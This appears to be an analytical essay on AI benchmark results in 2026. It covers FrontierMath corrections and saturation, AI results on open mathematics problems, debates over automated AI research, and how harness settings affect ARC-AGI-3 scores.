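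After people had checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |
| Private problems in the new version | 285 | 41 |

Corrections and removals together come to 147 of the 350 problems, which is the 42 percent.

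Epoch AI does not say how much of the resulting rise in scores came from the corrections, but the counts allow a rough estimate for Tier 4. Of the 48 private problems in the old version, 7 were removed and up to 12 were changed, so at least 29 were sound all along. If only those 29 were sound and models always failed the rest, the highest possible score was 60 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 of the 29 sound problems, or 66 percent. If it did equally well on the corrected problems, its score would rise from 40 to 66 percent with no change to the model.

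GPT-5 Pro provides a check, because Epoch AI retested it on the new version. Its six correct answers out of 29 predict a score of 21 percent, or 24 percent if we include a problem that Epoch AI credited to it in January. It scored 19.5 percent. The retest came after the tenfold increase in the token limit, so the larger limit seems to have made little difference, at least for this model.

| Model | Date of score | Old Tier 4 | Estimate for sound problems | New Tier 4 |
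|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025; June 2026 | 13% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 31% | 52% | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% | 62% | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 40% | 66% | |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | | | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | | | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | | | 100% |

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the figure of about 75 percent, which is roughly 9 points, or four problems, above the estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro. A change in Epoch AI's harness is an unlikely cause, because Epoch publishes the same instructions, tools and token limits for both versions, and its log for the new version records changes only to the problems. But whoever obtained the 40 percent in April may have used a different harness.

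The remaining gap could also be luck, or the corrected problems may have been easier than the rest. If GPT-5.5 Pro had failed all twelve before the correction and solved them all afterwards, the correction alone would have raised its score to 76 percent. But the estimate of 66 percent is too high if some faulty problems had earned points on the old version, which could happen when an error in the problem statement didn't change the expected answer.

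Errors also explain an apparent ceiling on scores in the lower tiers. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that when GPT-5 made 32 attempts at each problem in Tiers 1 to 3, the share it solved at least once rose from 29 to 46 percent, but each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before. All models together had solved 57 percent of the problems. The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so only 57 percent were sound.

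The exact match is probably a coincidence, but the faulty problems must account for much of the limit that Epoch AI saw. GPT-5's 46 percent comes to about 80 percent of the sound problems. By the spring, the best scores were clustered below the same limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 50.0 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.5 at 51.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 52.4. A reader at the time could easily have concluded that progress in mathematics was stalling with half the benchmark still unsolved.

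### From 88 percent to saturation

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the new version in June 2026. Stewart reports scores of 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. The Tier 4 record was 40 percent in April, so the record appeared to have risen 48 points in about seven weeks. By the estimate above, more than half of that rise came from the correction. On the same version of the test, Claude Fable 5 solved about five more of the 41 problems than GPT-5.5 did.

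The models that followed in July scored lower than Claude Fable 5 on the new Tier 4. OpenAI's table of results lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2 percent. Claude Fable 5 could have seemed an outlier for a couple of months, until GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem and scored 97.6 percent in a run that Epoch AI started on 30 August.

According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report of 12 September, GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last problem that no model had managed, and Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 percent.

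Tier 4 can no longer rank the best of these models, because their scores differ by only one or two problems, each worth 2.4 points. It still separates lower-scoring models. LLM Reference lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 78 percent and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 39 percent.

### Whether access to the problems helped OpenAI

If OpenAI's models had learned the answers in training, they should do better on the problems OpenAI has than on those Epoch AI held out. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

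| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems with solutions known to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The lower tiers show the pattern that contamination would produce and Tier 4 shows the reverse, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. In the lower tiers, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more nearly one time in five. The margin of error there is about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be zero or as large as 25 points. In Tier 4, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven about 7 percent of the time.

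More problems would reduce the noise, but the comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard, and they may not be. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved 50 percent of the held-out Tier 4 problems and 18 percent of the others. Knowing the answers can't make a model worse, so the held-out problems were probably easier, or fewer of them had errors. Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in the result, which is fair. But if the held-out problems were easier, access to the others could have raised scores on them without the comparison showing it.

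A better test would measure the same gap for models from companies that have never had access to the problems. If GPT-5.4 Pro's gap matched theirs, the problems themselves would explain it. If GPT-5.4 Pro did relatively better than those models on the problems OpenAI has, that would suggest contamination.

The later scores make the question of OpenAI's access much less important. Anthropic does not have that access, yet Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 in June and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95 percent in September. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed came from the held-out group, 13 held-out problems would remain, and the model must have solved at least 12 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol solved them all. Access may have added a few points to OpenAI's earlier scores, but it can't explain the rise to 100 percent if Epoch AI kept the held-out problems to itself.

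### How much of the rise was ability

GPT-5 Pro scored 19.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, in runs eleven weeks apart on Epoch AI's harness. That is a difference of 78 points, and the odds of a correct answer rose from about 1:4 to 40:1. Comparing GPT-5 Pro's original score of 13 percent with GPT-6 Astra's gives a gain of 85 points, of which about 7 come from the correction and changed conditions and the rest from better models.

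Over shorter periods, the proportions are very different. The correction probably accounts for about 26 of the 48 points between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same test, which is the best estimate of the gain in ability, though luck could account for part of a five-problem lead. The remaining 9 or so points could come from test conditions, chance or easier problems. Faulty problems had held down the old Tier 4 scores, so the correction revealed several months of progress at once.

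Test conditions mattered most at the beginning. They probably explain much of the 15-point disagreement over o3's score, which was larger than the rise from under 2 percent to the 10 percent Epoch AI measured. That rise is approximate, because Epoch AI used different code for its first tests in 2024.

FrontierMath measures the ability to find the correct final answer to a problem that a mathematician has already solved. GPT-6 Astra is close to perfect at this on Tier 4, but it solved only 3 percent of the 68 open problems it was given under a fixed budget in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

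## From mathematics tests to open research problems

An open problem in mathematics is a question that nobody has yet answered. Between August and November 2026, AI models solved or made progress on hundreds of them, including some of the most famous. The models can't have memorised solutions that did not exist, so these results are a useful check on what near-perfect benchmark scores mean. Because of these results, some observers also believe that AI will soon do AI research as well as people can.

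### What a test problem leaves out

Someone starting a FrontierMath problem knows that its author has already solved it, so it has an answer that existing methods can reach. Neither is certain for an open problem. The statement may be false, in which case time spent trying to prove it is wasted, or the method it needs may not exist yet, so much of the work is choosing what to try.

An open problem also needs a proof, and checking many cases doesn't provide one. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. On FrontierMath, however, numerical shortcuts can earn full marks, as they did on Jay Pantone's two problems.

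OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a case between mathematics tests and open research problems, a challenge of ten research-level problems whose authors already had solutions. The model had to write complete proofs in specialised fields, and OpenAI noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Expert review is slow and expensive, which is one reason benchmarks tend to use short answers.

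Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, removes most of the work of checking them. Once someone has translated a proof into Lean, a computer can check every step. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that is far easier than checking the whole argument.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

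*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, gives an idea of the range of results. One entry states that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians had known since 2018 that four are not enough. Another entry gives a nine-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture, which concerns cutting a shape into pieces of smaller diameter. Earlier counterexamples were in 64 or more dimensions.

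OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's smaller release two months earlier, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, readers could not tell whether the model had solved ten problems out of twenty or ten out of two thousand, which would be very different achievements.

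OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the October release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The three are a tiny share of the release, but one day is not long to look for mistakes.

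The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked proofs, noted in *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. The proofs in those roughly 325 papers are as secure as any in mathematics. OpenAI warned that some results in the other 400 or so "could have issues".

### Nine percent against ninety-eight

An unreleased model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 percent. Five weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The odds of success were about 1 to 10 on the first set of problems and 40 to 1 on the second, a factor of nearly 400. The unreleased model was presumably at least as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the gap must come from the problems.

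The comparison shows that a great deal of mathematics lies above the level at which FrontierMath saturates. It can't show how much, because the 9 percent depends on which problems OpenAI chose. If the company had added another 4,000 problems that the model couldn't solve, the same 372 results would have given a rate of under 5 percent.

The two sets of problems are also selected differently. Mathematicians have already solved every FrontierMath problem, but they have so far either failed to solve the open problems or never seriously tried. A model exactly as good as the best mathematicians would therefore do well on FrontierMath and badly on the open problems, so a low score on the open problems doesn't rule out very high ability.

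FrontierMath gives no credit for partial answers, while OpenAI's count of 372 includes problems on which the model only made progress, so the model's rate of complete solutions is lower than 9 percent. But three hours is a short time to spend on a research problem, and more time would probably have raised the rate.

FrontierMath Erdős is better suited to comparing models because its list of open problems and its budget are fixed. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and a later model's score on the same list would be a fair measure of improvement, at least at first. Published solutions can enter training data, so a benchmark made of open problems becomes less useful for comparing models as they solve more of it.

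### Three famous problems

Matrix multiplication is a basic operation in scientific computing and in AI. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large table reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37.

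The October manuscripts included a method with an exponent of at most 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.37 is about 3 billion and n^2.25 is 1 billion. (These figures leave out constant factors, which can be enormous.)

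One good method is enough to show that the exponent is at most 9/4, but a proof that it is at least 9/4 must cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so trial and error would not be enough. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the model can't have been guided by the consensus.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, the same unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

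Partial progress on an open problem can leak into training data, even though the solution can't. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, relays the account of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the problem for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained on them. If it had, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

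A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, followed in November 2026 and was found using AI. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that a simple formula for the number of primes below x is never off by much more than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception to the Riemann hypothesis. If a benchmark had asked only whether the hypothesis was true, any model could have scored the point by answering "yes" without attempting the proof, which was the only difficult part.

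### Whether the scores gave warning

| Date | Event | Best Tier 4 score at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Epoch AI and Daniel Litt discuss whether AI could ever solve a Millennium problem | 31% (old version) |
| About 1 August 2026 | OpenAI's ten results | 88% |
| By mid-September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | 98% |
| 6 October 2026 | The 722 manuscripts | 100% |
| November 2026 | Matrix multiplication lower bound; Riemann hypothesis | 100% |

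FrontierMath scores gave only a short warning of OpenAI's ten results on open problems. The record on the benchmark's hardest tier reached 88 percent only in June 2026, less than two months before those results. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra, the finished version of the model behind them, about a month afterward, so the open problems showed the model's ability before its FrontierMath score did.

From September onwards the benchmark was saturated, so its scores could not help predict later advances. They would have been the same whether the next problem solved was an obscure conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis.

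Some people came close to predicting AI's progress on open problems before benchmark scores were high. In September 2025, when the best models were solving less than a third of FrontierMath's easier tiers, a speaker on Epoch AI's podcast said they would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. AI solved it fourteen months later. The speaker was talking about what was possible, though, and gave no probability.

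Mathematicians were generally more cautious. Epoch AI titled its interview with Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, meaning that AI could remain strong at some kinds of mathematics and weak at others. A chapter of the mathematician Terence Tao's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is headed "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". The events of the autumn do not refute either view, since a model can prove famous conjectures and still be poor at deciding which questions are worth asking.

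Aaronson (2026) is less patient with such reservations in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. The computer scientist recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. Aaronson complains that people now act as if they had expected each new achievement all along and name a harder one as the real test.

### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

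Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) announced a new forecast that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, though the essay also cites measurements of faster progress inside AI companies.

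There is good evidence for Patel's first premise, that progress can be extremely fast where results are easy to check. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one of them solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

The next premise is that models did this without much of the deepest kind of originality. Patel credits their success to persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new areas of mathematics. Patel finds the achievement more striking because a Millennium problem turned out not to require those talents.

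Patel then argues that these strengths are even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and settling conjectures is only part of that. AI companies mostly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone knows why. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Several of its ingredients were already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have combined them two years earlier. An AI system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas might find many such improvements.

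All this depends on AI research also being easy to check. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measuring progress by the loss on held-out text, which is how badly a model predicts writing it did not see in training. Other suggested measures include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing a measure a model can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for instance, was built for translation but also proved good at generating text and images.

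That reply is fair about the past, when people chose which ideas to pursue and could reject the ones that only seemed good. An automated system that tries thousands of ideas against the same few measures is much more likely to find some that exploit flaws in those measures.

Patel cites a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The main improvements in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in anything else, so a system that could replace them could do it too.

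The last premise is that automated research would let each generation of AI design a better one, so that a single year would bring as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. The results in mathematics offer little support for this premise, because proving theorems does not by itself make a model better at proving them.

A failed attempt at AI research can also use far more computing power than a failed attempt at one of these problems. At a success rate of 9 percent, the model needed about eleven attempts per result. If failures took as long as successes, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which costs very little. Testing a new training method means training a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Eleven such tests on large models could use up a large part of a company's computing power. Patel's case is therefore strongest for improvements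 that researchers can test on a small scale.

### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent.

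Erdil attributes most of the disagreement to one idea, the software-only singularity. Even with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, better AI might find ways to use these resources more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and so on. To produce something like ten years of progress in six months, this loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to consider that likely.

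His earlier reasons were broader. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists slow progress in common sense and in acting independently over long periods. It also lists Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are often hard for machines. On this view, mathematics is a poor guide to full automation because computers were always likely to master it early.

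In 2025, Erdil told Epoch AI that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics in a November 2023 discussion. In April 2025, Patel asked why it would take another 30 years to automate all remote work, which would have meant about 2055. If the two forecasts are comparable, Erdil's estimate moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months. He may still be right about the feedback loop.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) helps to locate the disagreement with an economic model in which progress accelerates on its own only if two things improve fast enough. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it must need less and less computation for the tasks it already does. Neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that the first is probably improving fast enough and that the second is borderline. Across many runs of the model with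 different plausible values, progress accelerated on its own in 49 percent.

The 2026 proofs are evidence about the first condition, which already looked likely to hold. They provide much less evidence about the second, which contributes the most uncertainty to the model and is close to what Erdil doubts. The 49 percent figure is compatible with his 20 percent, because his also requires the explosion to happen before 2029 and to go far enough to surpass every human expert.

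The two sides differ less about the near future. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at games would fit Patel's forecast equally well, so it would do little to show who is right unless the models also learned unfamiliar games about as quickly as people do.

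## ARC-AGI: high scores and replacement tests

ARC-AGI has had three versions since 2019, the newest of which measures how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game compared with people. Models did badly on each version at first, but by November 2026 the best were scoring above 95 percent on all three, although on the third only in a favourable harness.

The replacement tests can help show what a score jump means. Much of the jump should carry over to the next version if it reflects general ability, but scores should collapse if it reflects skill at one kind of puzzle.

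### Why practice was not supposed to help

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, with a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow.

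Chollet wanted to prevent AI systems from succeeding through memory or massive practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that memorised answers don't help because every puzzle is different, and that each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, too few for statistical pattern-matching. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge of things like objects and symmetry. Those used for official scores are private. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 competition, says that two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private puzzles.

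The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and receives no instructions. In the first two versions, all the information is visible from the start, but in the third the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

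A model's score on each completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

These rules give weak play very low scores. A model that completes only the first level of every five-level game, in three times the baseline number of moves, scores 0.7 percent. A model that completes every level at that pace scores 11 percent, and it would reach 100 percent if it matched the baseline number of moves. A sudden jump is therefore more likely than it would be if the score only counted completed levels.

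A score of 100 percent is better than typical human performance. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

### From launch to high scores

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3 (2020): 0%; GPT-4o (2024): 5% | o3 preview (December 2024): 75.7%; Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): 98.5% |
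| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3 (May 2025): 3% | Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025): 37.6%; Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): 89.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026): 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026): 0.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026): 7.8%; Claude Opus 5 (July 2026): 30.2%; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 62.7%; GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026): 70.3% |

The first big jump came in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year, though OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The jump was much larger for general-purpose models than for AI as a whole. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the three ARC-AGI benchmarks, reports that a system built for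 these puzzles had already reached 55.5 percent in ARC Prize's 2024 competition.

o3 scored far lower on the second version of the test. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3 percent in the May 2025 paper that introduced it, while ARC Prize lists 6.5 percent for o3's high setting. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of the models it has tested.

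In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Within a few months, the record rose from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

### What the adapted harness supplied

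In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the third version in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard harness. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported both standard figures that month.)

The difference is mostly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames. Older information survived only if the model had copied it into more recent notes.

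OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the second, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted settings like these as long as they are available to all users, were not developed for the benchmark, and are clearly reported along with the cost. The foundation now tests models both ways and calls the second harness the Provider Adapter.

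ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This is likely because a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that work goes into private reasoning, which the harness deletes. The adapted harness still added 61 points with reasoning turned off, when there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve, so compaction probably matters a great deal.

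Most of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent came from the model, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing them for that reason, but its headline overstates the harness's effect. In the standard harness, the gain was still 55 points in eight weeks. With memory settings turned on for both models, it was about 60 points, though this comparison is rough because GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games and GPT-6 Astra played private ones.

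The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on that score. The adapted score is better for judging what a model can do as its developer deploys it. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, presumably with Anthropic's own settings, so GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead under adapted conditions.

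The adapted score is also fairer to compare with human results, because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves. The foundation, however, thinks a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement, but a model may fail because it takes poor notes, even if it learns games well.

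### The case that the gains were narrow

GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the second version of ARC-AGI in July 2026 but 7.8 percent on the third. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had already concluded from results on an early preview of the third version that systems good at static puzzles could not learn on their own.

The weakness of this argument is that the foundation creates new versions to find what current models can't do. It also let outside teams test AI systems on early versions of the games. A test designed to expose a gap will usually begin with low scores, however general the models' earlier gains were. OpenAI's experiment also showed that part of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble was forgetting.

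The training data provides better evidence of narrowness. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although the prompt had not explained the code or mentioned ARC-AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle is no longer very new to the model, even if nobody has leaked it. The foundation believes this happened with both early versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it.

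High scores on the second version also didn't reliably predict high scores on the third. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the second version, 83.9 and 81.7 percent, but score 72.4 and 2.6 percent on the third. The list doesn't include the harness, which could account for part of this roughly 28-fold gap, but switching between the two memory settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

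Systems built for the benchmark can also do well without a frontier model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs a compressed open model on a single graphics processor. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and saves what it learns in files. It scored 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56 percent on the private games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 5.8 percent in the foundation's October test.

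A purpose-built harness can raise a strong model's score even more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent with this harness, compared with 13 percent on the same public games in the standard harness. Replaying games with low scores and keeping the better result helped somewhat. The designers could also study these games beforehand, and such harnesses don't always work on other games. In the foundation's tests, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

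### The case for a general ability

The main evidence that the gains weren't confined to one type of puzzle is how quickly scores rose on each new version. AI systems took about five years to pass 50 percent on the first version, between nine and fifteen months on the second and just over five months on the third, even in the standard harness. If each gain had been that narrow, developers would have had to start again each time, and the change from static grids to games should have slowed them down.

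The faster recovery of scores on later versions is less impressive than it looks, because it could reflect more targeted effort as well as more general ability. GPT-3 did not yet exist when the first version came out, so most of those five years went into developing language models. Later versions arrived when models were already strong and companies were competing for the top score. The third version's scoring also makes a rise look more abrupt.

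The order in which models succeed on the two versions is harder to explain by targeted effort alone. Every model in the foundation's list that scored above 11 percent on the third version also scored above 80 percent on the second. Whatever produces high scores on the second version's grid puzzles seems necessary for doing well on the third version's games, but it isn't sufficient, since Inkling 2 Small did well only on the puzzles.

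Before the launch, the foundation also wrongly predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. Two months earlier, Zeng and colleagues had needed a special harness to produce something similar.

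A run that uses few moves can still be expensive. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

On balance, the evidence favours a real gain in learning ability beyond the original grid puzzles. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that don't have fixed rules and a definite way to win, as these games do.

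### What the ARC Prize team concludes, and what would settle it

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. It notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world. It is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, also accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance and says the key unknown is how robustly it can model new situations.

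Another set of grid games would help only a little. A high score would show that the model hadn't memorised the old games, but it could still come from heavy practice with the format. A better test would use a different format, perhaps with chance events or goals that change during play, and would be given to models whose training ended before the test was announced. The designers would need to adjust the difficulty using only human testers, because discarding tasks that current models could solve would again guarantee low scores. If models then did well on their first attempt, that would be strong evidence of general ability.

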